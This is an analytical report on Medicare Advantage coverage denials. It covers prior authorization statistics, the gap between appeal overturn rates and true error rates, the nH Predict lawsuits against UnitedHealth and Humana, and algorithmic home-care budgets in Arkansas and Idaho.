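Averages can hide harm to a few patients here, as they could in a trial of review. In Shi's Florida sample, admissions fell by 5 percentage points in the group most affected. If one in ten of the patients who missed an admission came back to hospital because of it, returns would rise by 0.5 percentage points in that group, but by only 0.07 points among all patients who arrived after midnight.

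Researchers can look for such people by dividing the sample, as Evans and Garthwaite did with newborns. Shi also checked older patients, poorer patients and those with many chronic conditions, and found no increase in returns among them. This method works when the people at risk share a trait recorded in the data. Mrs. Dolan's risk comes from the combination of a slow-healing hip, stairs at home and no one to help her at night, and most billing records would show only the hip.

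The RAND researchers looked at each patient's condition on the day of discharge, so they did not need to know in advance who was at risk. Draper and colleagues recommended assessing more systematically whether patients are ready to leave. They also wanted Medicare to keep collecting clinical details for as long as it used fixed payments, since their data ended in 1986, three years after those payments began.

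## What audits and appeals show about wrongful denials

Appeals and audits examine care that payers refused. Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they deny and how many denials they later reverse, and the federal health department's inspector general once had physicians review a sample of denied cases. These records contain little information about what happened to the patients' health, but they help show how often plans refuse care that Medicare's rules cover.

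### Requests, denials and delays

Medicare Advantage plans decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, about 1.7 per member, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent, in full or in part. About a quarter of these denials were partial, such as approving 10 therapy sessions when the physician had asked for 14.

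An insurer's denial rate depends partly on how often it requires approval. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance 4.2 percent, but Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 members. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9 percent of requests in fiscal year 2024, but it required approval for only a short list of services and received about two requests per 100 beneficiaries.

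Insurers have since posted figures for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports a denial rate of 12 percent for standard requests in Medicare Advantage. This rate excludes urgent requests and smaller insurers, so its difference from the 7.7 percent for 2024 does not show that plans became stricter.

Medicare Advantage plans deny the most expensive post-acute care much more often than less expensive care. In June 2026 the inspector general published two reports on requests made in June 2024 to 19 companies that together covered 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The companies denied 65 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54 percent for rehabilitation hospitals and 12 percent for skilled nursing facilities. Healthcare Dive reported that the three largest companies, UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, each denied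 more than 70 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals.

HHS OIG found that 19 companies denied between 0.4 and 23 percent of requests for skilled nursing. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that for-profit companies denied 13 percent and nonprofits 8 percent. All 19 must follow the same Medicare coverage rules, and the differences among their members are probably too small to explain so wide a range. Some companies are therefore probably deciding some requests wrongly, but the rates do not show which companies.

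Denial rates also varied with who reviewed the request. The contractor naviHealth denied 14 percent of requests for skilled nursing, companies that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. Companies and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Some companies told the inspector general that these residents could return to their nursing home and have occasional nursing visits or outpatient therapy there. Others said that residents with severe conditions such as dementia might be unable to participate meaningfully in daily therapy. The first reason is plausible, since nursing homes can profit by sending residents to hospital and back. The second resembles the "improvement standard" that the *Jimmo* settlement was supposed to end.

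Members who appealed a nursing facility denial waited about six days for a decision, and 17 percent waited ten days or more. Most would have spent that time in the hospital. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes at length from the inspector general's report on the two kinds of hospital. That report cites research linking longer waits for rehabilitation after a brain injury to less recovery of function. Patients with complications may wait longer, so the delay may not have caused all of the difference.

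### From overturn rate to error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that a plan reverses, while the error rate is the share of all denials that were wrong. Most people don't appeal, so the two rates are equal only if appealed denials are typical of the rest.

At the rates the inspector general found, plans deny 120 of every 1,000 requests for a skilled nursing stay like Mrs. Dolan's. Patients or their physicians appeal 18 percent of the denials, or about 22, and the plans reverse 95 percent of those, or between 20 and 21. No one reviews the other 98. Counting the reversed denials as wrong, as the plans themselves did, the share of the 120 denials that were wrong is between about 17 percent, if all 98 were correct, and 99 percent, if all 98 were mistakes.

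If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and plans reverse a share *o* of those, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between *a* × *o* and *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*). The width of this range, 1 − *a*, depends only on the share of denials appealed, not on how often plans reverse them.

| Type of care | Requests that plans denied | Denials that patients appealed | Appealed denials that plans reversed | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
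|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |

The first three rows use the inspector general's figures for June 2024, and the last uses KFF's count. Newspapers led with the 95 percent overturn rate for skilled nursing, but plans reversed only about 21 denials per 1,000 requests for that care, compared with 72 for rehabilitation hospitals and 84 for long-term care hospitals. Ranking the three by overturn rate reverses their order.

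Narrowing the range requires a guess about the people who did not appeal. Some probably accepted a denial because they had a weak case or were content to go home. If unappealed nursing facility denials were wrong half as often as appealed ones, 56 percent of all the denials were wrong. But patients also give up for reasons unrelated to their case. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), Miranda Yaver, a health policy scholar at the University of Pittsburgh, said that older people in cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. The patients least able to appeal may therefore be among those who most need the care.

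UnitedHealth received 42 percent of the nursing facility appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7 percent of them. The reversal rate across all companies was 95 percent, so the others must have reversed about 92 percent of the denials appealed to them. When almost every appeal succeeds, whether a patient gets care after a denial depends mostly on whether someone appeals for them. Brot and colleagues found something similar with drugs, which many patients went without because nobody asked for approval.

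### When physicians re-read the files

A random sample of denials avoids this problem because it includes denials that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 247 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest companies issued in the first week of June 2019.

Coding experts first checked each denial against the rule the company had cited. When the dispute was about medical necessity, a physician in a suitable specialty read the records. If that physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and had to agree, and a coding expert then confirmed that the request met Medicare's rules. If the first physician thought the care was unnecessary, the denial usually counted as correct without a second reading. The method therefore had stronger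 safeguards against labeling a correct denial wrongful than against missing a wrongful one.

The audit estimated that 13.3 percent of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.9 to 19.3 percent. According to KFF's data, plans reversed more than 80 percent of the denials that patients appealed in the same year. Treating that overturn rate as the error rate for all denials would have overstated the share of denials that were wrongful about sixfold.

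Three months later, the companies had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong denials. They had reversed every one that someone appealed, so the rest apparently stood because no one appealed them. The lack of an appeal was therefore poor evidence that a denial was right. But far fewer than 98 percent of unappealed denials turned out to be wrong, so both extremes of the range are misleading for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

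Many of the wrong denials came from companies' own criteria. In two cases, the companies applied rules that traditional Medicare does not have. One refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its criteria allowed only one such device in five years and the patient had received a cane in that time. The physicians found from the therapy notes that the patient could not walk safely with a cane. The other refused an MRI scan to a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment.

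Post-acute care was one of the three most prominent kinds of care among the wrong denials. In one case, a patient with a skin infection and bedsores could stand for only a few minutes and could no longer use a rolling walker. The company offered home visits instead of a skilled nursing facility, then reversed its decision on appeal. The sample was too small to estimate an error rate for post-acute care alone, so the 13 percent figure cannot be used as the rate for nursing facilities.

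ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reported that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, blamed many of the mistakes on unclear guidance from Medicare. The complaint had some basis. The inspector general could not tell whether CMS would have allowed some of the companies' extra criteria, so a few of these denials may have been permissible at the time even though traditional Medicare would have paid. A rule that took effect in January 2024 left plans less room for such criteria, but five months later some companies were still denying more than a fifth of nursing facility requests, while others denied almost none.

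### The alleged 90 percent error rate

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, naviHealth's prediction tool. They allege that the tool has a 90 percent error rate, based on their claim that the company or a judge reverses more than 90 percent of appealed denials. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal.

The complaint's appeal and reversal rates are consistent with almost any rate of wrongful denials. If patients appeal two denials in 1,000 and win 90 percent of the time, reversals account for 0.18 percent of denials. The other 998 were never appealed, so we can't tell from these rates how many of them were wrong.

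Even a reliable count of wrong denials would not give the error rate of nH Predict, because the tool only makes an estimate, and people decide afterwards whether to deny coverage. The tool might predict 16 days for Mrs. Dolan when she needs 24, and do no harm because a nurse keeps approving her stay. Or it might correctly predict 24 days, and a medical director might still end coverage on day 16. Measuring the tool's accuracy would require comparing its estimates with what patients needed, but records of past stays do not show what they needed.

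The inspector general found that plans reversed 97 percent of appealed naviHealth denials. Like the 90 percent figure, this rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't measure how often naviHealth's denials were wrong overall. LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, nevertheless treats it as how often the company's algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong. If patients appealed 18 percent of naviHealth's denials, the rate across all companies, then plans reversed about 17 percent of its denials, or 2.4 percent of the requests it handled. Those requests were also for admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about when coverage ends after admission. LeadingAge notes that the reports leave out requests to continue a stay, of which facilities submit an average of two to four per patient.

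None of this clears naviHealth. A contractor that loses nearly every appeal is either making poor first decisions or conceding appeals without examining them, and a company that saw those results for years had reason to find out which. The families could be right that nH Predict led to many wrongful denials, but the 90 percent figure doesn't show how many there were.

### The insurers' replies

AHIP responds to the 2026 reports mainly by arguing that hospitals often send incomplete requests and supply the missing records on appeal. If so, a plan that reverses a denial would be responding to new information rather than correcting a bad decision. AHIP also objects, in Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, that the reports do not separate denials on medical grounds from those over paperwork, uncovered services or facilities outside the plan's network.

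Some of the denials that plans reversed may have been justified under the rules. Going by KFF's appeal and overturn rates, plans reversed at least 6 percent of all their denials in 2019, but the 2022 audit classed only 2.8 percent of denials as both wrong and later reversed. The comparison is rough, because the audit followed cases for only three months and the true share could be as high as 5.7 percent.

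The same audit found companies asking for records they already had. One refused a $3,674 Botox treatment for incontinence, saying it lacked information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, though that information was in the file. Missing records also do not easily explain why plans reversed 95 percent of appealed denials for nursing facilities but 43 percent for rehabilitation hospitals, since the same hospitals send both kinds of request. And if a missing document is the only thing keeping Mrs. Dolan out of a nursing facility, a phone call could get it without a denial and a six-day wait.

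KFF's suggestion that plans concede to avoid outside review fits the difference between the settings. Conceding a nursing facility stay costs a plan much less than conceding a stay in a long-term care hospital, for which traditional Medicare paid $43,000 on average in 2023. But a plan has less reason to avoid outside review when its denial is sound, so conceding for this reason is still some evidence that the plan expected to lose.

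AHIP's third reply is that much post-acute care is unnecessary. It cites the inspector general's own 2018 estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion, 84 percent of the money the audit covered, for care that was not reasonable and necessary. If anything close to that share of traditional Medicare's stays failed the rules, a plan that refused half of all requests for these hospitals might be applying the rules correctly. But the estimate is less solid than it looks. The inspector general revisited the question after the hospitals objected, and HHS OIG's *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026) reports that reviewers read the requirements differently. The estimate also doesn't apply to nursing facilities.

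The association also cites an analysis it commissioned from the data firm Inovalon, in which Medicare Advantage members did better than similar people in traditional Medicare. One of the cited results, 126 percent fewer readmissions, is impossible because readmissions cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The other results may partly reflect who chooses to join a plan, and they do not show that the denied requests were for unnecessary care.

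The Better Medicare Alliance, another group that supports the plans, told Healthcare Dive that insurers have dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024. That saves physicians work, but it may not reduce denials. A plan that stopped reviewing only the services it nearly always approved would deny about as many requests as before.

### What a random re-review would settle

The HHS Office of Inspector General plans to review medical records for a sample of post-acute cases. If the sample includes denials that nobody appealed, the review could replace the 17 to 99 percent range for the error rate with an estimate. A random sample of 400 nursing facility denials would measure the rate to within about five percentage points. With 400 denials from naviHealth and 400 from plans that review their own requests, physician reviewers could reliably detect a ten-point gap between the two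 groups.

Having physicians read each file twice would show whether wrongful denials came from missing documents or faulty review. They would first see only what the plan had on the day of the denial, then also see whatever arrived later. A denial that looks wrong only on the second reading resulted from missing documents, while one that looks wrong on both resulted from faulty review. The physicians should not know which company issued the denial or whether anyone appealed.

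The reviewing physicians' own mistakes would also affect the result. Suppose 20 percent of denials are wrong, and a physician misjudges one file in ten, whether the denial was correct or not. The physician will then report that 26 percent are wrong, after wrongly faulting 8 percent of all denials and missing errors in 2 percent. If two physicians read every file separately and the audit published how often they disagreed, readers could judge how far to trust the result. They could also see how many cases competent physicians would judge differently, where calling the plan "wrong" means little.

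Audits should sample approvals as well as denials. Plans approved about 880 of every 1,000 nursing facility requests, and nobody knows how many of those patients could have managed at home. A plan that refuses few necessary stays may be judging requests carefully or approving nearly all of them. Auditors have to review both kinds of decision to tell which, and to learn whether a plan with a low denial rate wastes money.

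Insurers could do some of this themselves. In November 2026, UnitedHealth published a review that found minor problems with how it writes its medical policies, but Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, points out that the review did not examine how staff apply them. Yaver proposes a cheaper step, making plans give a reason whenever they reverse a denial. That would separate bad first decisions from billing errors and changes in a patient's condition, but only for patients who appeal, and the plans would choose the reasons.

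Auditors cannot tell from rereading case files whether a refusal hurt anyone. The inspector general could match the cases to Medicare's records of later hospital stays and deaths, then compare patients whom one company wrongly refused with similar patients whom a more lenient company approved. Those records would still miss anyone who got worse at home.

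## The nH Predict case: from an estimated stay to the end of coverage

Rereading a denied request can show that the denial was wrong, but not how the payer's staff reached it. A class action, a Senate investigation and reporting by the health news outlet STAT have revealed much of how staff reach denials at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews post-acute care. UnitedHealth and its critics agree on many of the steps, but disagree about whether naviHealth's software, nH Predict, in effect decides when payment stops.

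### What the tool estimates

NaviHealth began reviewing post-acute care for UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020. The fullest account of nH Predict is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from the company's managers. One of them, Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, says the tool estimates how much function a patient may regain, how intensive her therapy will be, how long she will stay, how likely she is to return to hospital and how much help she will need after discharge. It also shows where similar patients went next.

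The patients suing UnitedHealth allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), drawing on STAT's reporting, that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes the same kind of matching and adds existing health conditions to the list. For Mrs. Dolan, the tool would look for people of about 81 who had a broken hip, lived alone and could not get out of bed unaided. It might then estimate a 16-day stay based on how long they stayed.

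Druga says that the model's data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities and the tool relies on the "past experience of similarly situated members". If so, nH Predict estimates how long such patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay. Druga does not say whether the data include stays that naviHealth cut short. If they do, naviHealth's past refusals will lower the tool's later estimates.

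Druga says that the tool informs facilities, patients and families as well as naviHealth's own staff, but the plaintiffs allege that naviHealth rarely shares the reports and that employees have refused requests for them, calling the information proprietary. Without the estimate, a family cannot tell whether coverage is ending on the predicted day.

### From the estimate to the notice

NaviHealth has about 2,300 clinicians, according to UnitedHealth Group, and they review care for other insurers too. About 460 of them handle prior authorization, and about 1,500 are care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists and follow patients during a stay. The company also has the equivalent of 122 full-time medical directors.

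Once Mrs. Dolan enters the facility, a coordinator uses the estimate to plan the discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. The estimate also helps the coordinator choose the date of the next review, when she will collect the facility's records and check whether Mrs. Dolan still qualifies for coverage. Druga says the coordinator is responsible for the schedule and sets it using her own clinical judgment.

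At the review, the coordinator may approve more days herself but may not refuse them. If she cannot establish that the stay is still medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director. The director compares the records with Medicare's criteria and either approves more days or ends coverage, in which case Mrs. Dolan gets her notice.

These rules should protect patients, because they make it easier to approve days than to refuse them. But a coordinator who cannot refuse care still decides which cases go to a medical director, who can refuse it, and roughly when they go. Medical directors do not review the stays she extends on her own.

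The review schedule also makes the best-known evidence against the tool harder to interpret. STAT's first article on nH Predict described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder who lived alone. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. A staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes what appears to be the same case, from June 2019. The insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth. KFF Health News reported that patients, care providers and advocates in several states had noticed the same match between the predicted discharge date and the end of coverage.

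NaviHealth's staff may have treated the estimate as the end date, or they may have used it only to schedule a review, at which a physician who ignored the estimate found that the patient no longer qualified. Coverage can end only after a review, so refusals would cluster around the predicted day in both cases.

The share of patients who get more days at that review would help tell the two apart. In the earlier example of an unbiased model, half of patients still need care on the predicted day, so if physicians judged each patient's need, about half of the reviews should lead to more days. If nearly all of them ended coverage, the estimate would be binding in practice, even if a physician signed each denial.

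UnitedHealth also admits that from 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth's reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for a nursing facility stay to a medical director, so they ran the reports for exactly those patients whom the plan might refuse to admit. UnitedHealth's lawyers write that the directors "have never relied on" the tool to deny such requests, but Druga does not claim that much in the paragraph of her statement that they cite. Elsewhere she swears, in the present tense, that naviHealth "does not use" the tool or its reports to deny care. Andrea Vogler, the physician who oversees the training of the medical directors, does not mention nH Predict in her statement. There is therefore little sworn evidence about what directors did with the reports before May 2023.

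The Senate staff found notes to a January 2022 presentation in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine" the best placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the staff that the notes were mistaken if they suggested that the algorithm made admission decisions.

It is hard to tell how much time the directors have for each file. UnitedHealthcare denied about 74,500 requests for admission to post-acute facilities in 2022, according to Senate staff figures. If 122 directors had signed all of the denials, each would have signed about 610 that year, or two to three per working day, which would leave time to read the records. But the directors also handle requests they approve, ongoing stays and cases from other insurers, and UnitedHealth's filing gives no numbers for those.

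### The 1 percent target

STAT's investigation *Denied by AI* reports that naviHealth set an overall target for 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. Employees told STAT that they had to keep almost exactly to the predicted stays or risk losing their jobs. The plaintiffs repeat these claims and add that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the estimates, whether or not the patient needed more care.

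UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. UnitedHealth Group argued in a court filing that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care, but it did not say there whether the 1 percent target existed. It offered documents to show that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny, but those documents would not address a complaint about pressure on coordinators.

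How strict the target is depends on whether the company applies it to each patient's stay or to the average. If each stay had to be within 1 percent of the estimate, a 16-day estimate would allow a difference of less than four hours, which would make the estimate the end date and leave no room for judgment. A target for the average stay is looser, because Mrs. Dolan could stay for 24 days if other patients left sooner than predicted.

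A target for the average over a few patients can still be very restrictive. Suppose that a coordinator has 20 patients, that the tool predicts 16 days for each, and that its errors have a standard deviation of 8.4 days, as in the earlier example. To meet the target, the patients' total stay must be within 3.2 days of the predicted 320. If Mrs. Dolan needs eight days more than predicted, the other 19 patients must together use at least 4.8 days fewer than predicted.

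| Stays in the average | Chance of landing within 1 percent if every patient stays exactly as long as she needs |
|---|---|
| 20 (one coordinator's patients at one time) | 7% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 10,000 (a large company) | 94% |

Across a whole company, a result within 1 percent may therefore show only that the tool is right on average. But a coordinator who gave all 20 of her patients exactly the right number of days would miss the target 93 percent of the time. She would have to let the estimates influence her decisions to meet it reliably. She cannot refuse days, but she can schedule reviews earlier or refer more patients to a medical director.

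STAT reported an "overall" target, which suggests an average, but it also reported pressure on individual employees. Managers could have created that pressure by holding each coordinator to the company's figure. NaviHealth's performance reviews should show whether they did.

### Denial rates before and after naviHealth

The Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. According to the staff, denials of nursing facility stays grew fastest after naviHealth took over the work, and 2022 was naviHealth's first full year. The table gives the share of admission requests that each insurer denied before any appeal.

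| Year | UnitedHealthcare, nursing facility | UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospital | UnitedHealthcare, long-term care hospital | Humana, nursing facility | CVS, nursing facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 4.5% | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

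A change inside UnitedHealthcare probably caused the rise in its nursing facility denial rate. The pandemic and Medicare's temporary rule changes affected all three insurers, but the rate rose by 11 percentage points at UnitedHealthcare, one point at CVS and not at all at Humana. The Senate staff also found no sign that Medicare Advantage members had come to need less post-acute care.

The figures are much weaker evidence that nH Predict caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates also rose steeply for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, and Druga swears that naviHealth does not use the tool for either. Stricter reviewers or a change of policy could have raised all three rates. Humana's contract with naviHealth covered use of the tool, then called LiveSafe, from August 2017, yet Humana's denial rate for nursing facilities was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019.

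The date naviHealth started is also uncertain. The Senate staff relied on the agenda of a March 2021 meeting, which announced that UnitedHealthcare was moving post-acute care to naviHealth. Druga says naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019. If she is right, 2020 was its first full year, and naviHealth was already doing at least part of the reviewing while the nursing facility rate tripled from 4.1 percent that year over the next two years.

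In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a separate model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to its staff. An internal committee's minutes recorded that reviews had become faster and denials more frequent. The company attributed the extra denials to unfavourable evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That could be true, since a tool that finds relevant records should change some decisions. But the minutes do not show that anyone checked whether the model also missed evidence in the patient's favour.

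These rates cover requests for admission. The lawsuit centres on coverage that ended during a stay, and the Senate staff did not publish a rate for that. They called the admission figures troubling regardless of whether software or people were responsible.

The Senate staff also found that the company knew its decisions were often overturned on appeal. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to identify post-acute cases that were likely to lead to an appeal. An email the next month referred to "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates". One of the organisers wrote that the aim was to make the correct decision earlier and avoid the appeal. A company could also use the same model to predict which patients would not appeal, but the Senate staff did not report that anyone did this.

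### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The families of two patients who had died were among the first to sue, in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans who lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. The table summarises the complaint's allegations about four of the patients.

| Patient | When coverage ended | Result of the appeal | What followed |
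|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Lokken, 91, broken leg and ankle | July 2022, after 20 days | Rejected | His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later |
| Glennette Kell, damaged knee and artery | September 2023, after about two and a half weeks | Won the first appeal, lost a later one | She paid about $10,000 to stay, unable to walk |
| Carol Clemens, dangerously low blood oxygen | January 2024, after about two weeks | Rejected | She fell at home within days and then had a brain bleed |
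| Frank Perry, concussion and facial fractures | May 2023, after about ten days' notice-free coverage | Rejected twice | He fell the day after he went home, and several more times that year |

The outcomes are grave, but they do not show what part the software played. The complaint gives no predicted length of stay for Lokken, Kell or Clemens, so a reader cannot compare the prediction with the day coverage ended. Independent reviewers, who had no stake in naviHealth's targets, upheld the decisions to stop paying for Clemens and Perry, though they may have been wrong. The parties also dispute some facts. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare refused to admit Perry to a rehabilitation hospital, but UnitedHealth Group says its records show an approval.

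Kell's case shows how a patient can win an appeal and gain little. An independent reviewer ruled in her favour on 27 September, but UnitedHealthcare had sent her a second denial the day before. She allegedly asked after each denial which physician had made the decision, and the company would not tell her.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on whether a patient should have received more care and whether a clinical decision was reasonable. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both concern a document that UnitedHealthcare gives its members, in which the company promises that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make the decisions. In June 2025 he confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of that document's terms.

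The case may therefore establish who made the decisions but not whether they were right. Even who made them could depend on what counts as a decision by a physician. The court has not said whether the company would keep its promise if a medical director signed off on ending coverage whenever the predicted day arrived.

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the exchange of evidence at first to the named patients' cases, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. Her main ruling on evidence, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to 2017, on how it handles nursing facility claims. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on why naviHealth built nH Predict, what benefits it expected, and whether it meant the tool to replace physicians' decisions. The order also covers the performance reviews, pay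 and discipline of care coordinators, which should help settle the dispute about targets. UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Elkins did not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what naviHealth wanted from the tool without being able to test its predictions. UnitedHealth has offered records for a random sample of the members the plaintiffs want to represent, and says the plaintiffs never replied. If those records included the estimates, they could show how often a review on the predicted day led to more coverage.

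Elkins postponed the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. But she wrote that the Senate report "confirmed" that denials of post-acute claims more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The rise is in the report, but the Senate staff dated the change to 2021 and did not establish its cause. She made the remark to explain why the plaintiffs could see older documents, not as a finding that the tool raised denials.

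In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid, because their premiums paid for reviews by clinicians and they got an algorithm instead. In *Batas*, Prudential's members could not sue as a class because each would have had to prove that the refused care was necessary. If the loss is an inflated premium, no one has to review individual patients' medical records to prove it.

UnitedHealth invokes the filed-rate doctrine, which bars damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. It argues that the doctrine applies because Medicare reviews the plans' bids. The members' lawyers reply in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they are challenging the company's failure to provide a service, not the price. They also want to know what UnitedHealth told Medicare about nH Predict, since a regulator could hardly have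 approved a practice it did not know about. On 1 September 2026 Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence, without deciding whether it is valid. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that ruling and gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue as a class. A trial could begin in December 2027 at the earliest. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care.

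### Barrows v. Humana

Two Humana members filed a similar lawsuit in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. One of them, JoAnne Barrows, was 86 when she broke her leg. She alleges that her doctor told her to put no weight on it for six weeks and that Humana stopped paying for her rehabilitation after about two. In August 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue.

Humana wrote in its internal policies that clinicians should keep the authority to decide, and it preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In a passage about outside contractors, however, it used "artificial intelligence". The Senate staff suggested that naviHealth may therefore have had more freedom to leave people out of decisions. The wording is weak evidence of this, and the staff acknowledged that they had not established how much Humana used such tools to deny requests.

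The two cases differ in their evidence on denial rates, which could matter at trial. The Minnesota plaintiffs can point to a steep rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials after naviHealth arrived. Humana already had its naviHealth contract when the Senate staff's figures begin, and its denials of nursing facility stays did not rise, so Barrows will have to rely more on what happened in individual reviews.

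## Formulas that set hours of home care in public programmes

UnitedHealth's defence is that its staff were free to depart from nH Predict. Officials in Arkansas, Idaho and Australia could not use that defence for programmes that pay for help at home with washing, dressing, eating and moving about, because the programmes' rules made a formula's result binding on the person who had assessed the patient.

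### Arkansas: hours by group

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays attendants to help people with severe physical disabilities. For decades a nurse judged how many hours a week each person needed. Under a rule that took effect in 2016, nurses still asked the assessment questions, but a scoring system called Resource Utilization Groups set the hours. The software used some of the answers to sort each person into a group with a set number of hours. If, hypothetically, the groups were set at 16, 24 and 32 hours, someone who needed 27 would get either 24 or 32, and a single answer might determine which. Nurses could not add hours when they thought the result was too low.

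*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, reports cuts of 20 to 50 percent that affected about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme. He describes clients who lay in their own waste, got bedsores and missed medical appointments. The plaintiffs in state court alleged an average loss of 43 percent, which would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half. All of these figures come from the plaintiffs' side.

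The lawsuits also revealed errors in the software. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes problems. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which changed the hours of hundreds of people, mostly downwards. Each mistake in the formula affected everyone in the state with the condition, rather than one nurse's patients, and no nurse had the power to correct it for an individual patient.

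In the federal case, which came first, the judge declined in July 2016 to stop the state from using the assessment tool, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). That November, after a trial, he ruled for one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, on her claims about the notice the state had sent her, and issued a permanent injunction. The case's docket on Justia shows that he dismissed her claims about hearings but left her free to bring them again.

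A state judge temporarily barred the cuts, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the court agreed that the plaintiffs would probably win and that losing the hours would harm them irreparably. They mainly argued that the state had not properly told the public that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. The trial judge struck the rule down on that ground in 2018. Neither court decided how many hours anyone needed, so Arkansas could have adopted the same formula again with better notice.

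### Idaho: a budget from 733 records

Idaho's formula set an annual budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor visited and filled in a six-page inventory of needs, and software converted the answers into a dollar amount. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes the calculation for one woman. It started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for her other answers. These amounts came from a regression, which uses past records to estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers spending when the others stay the same. The woman then had to plan her services within the total.

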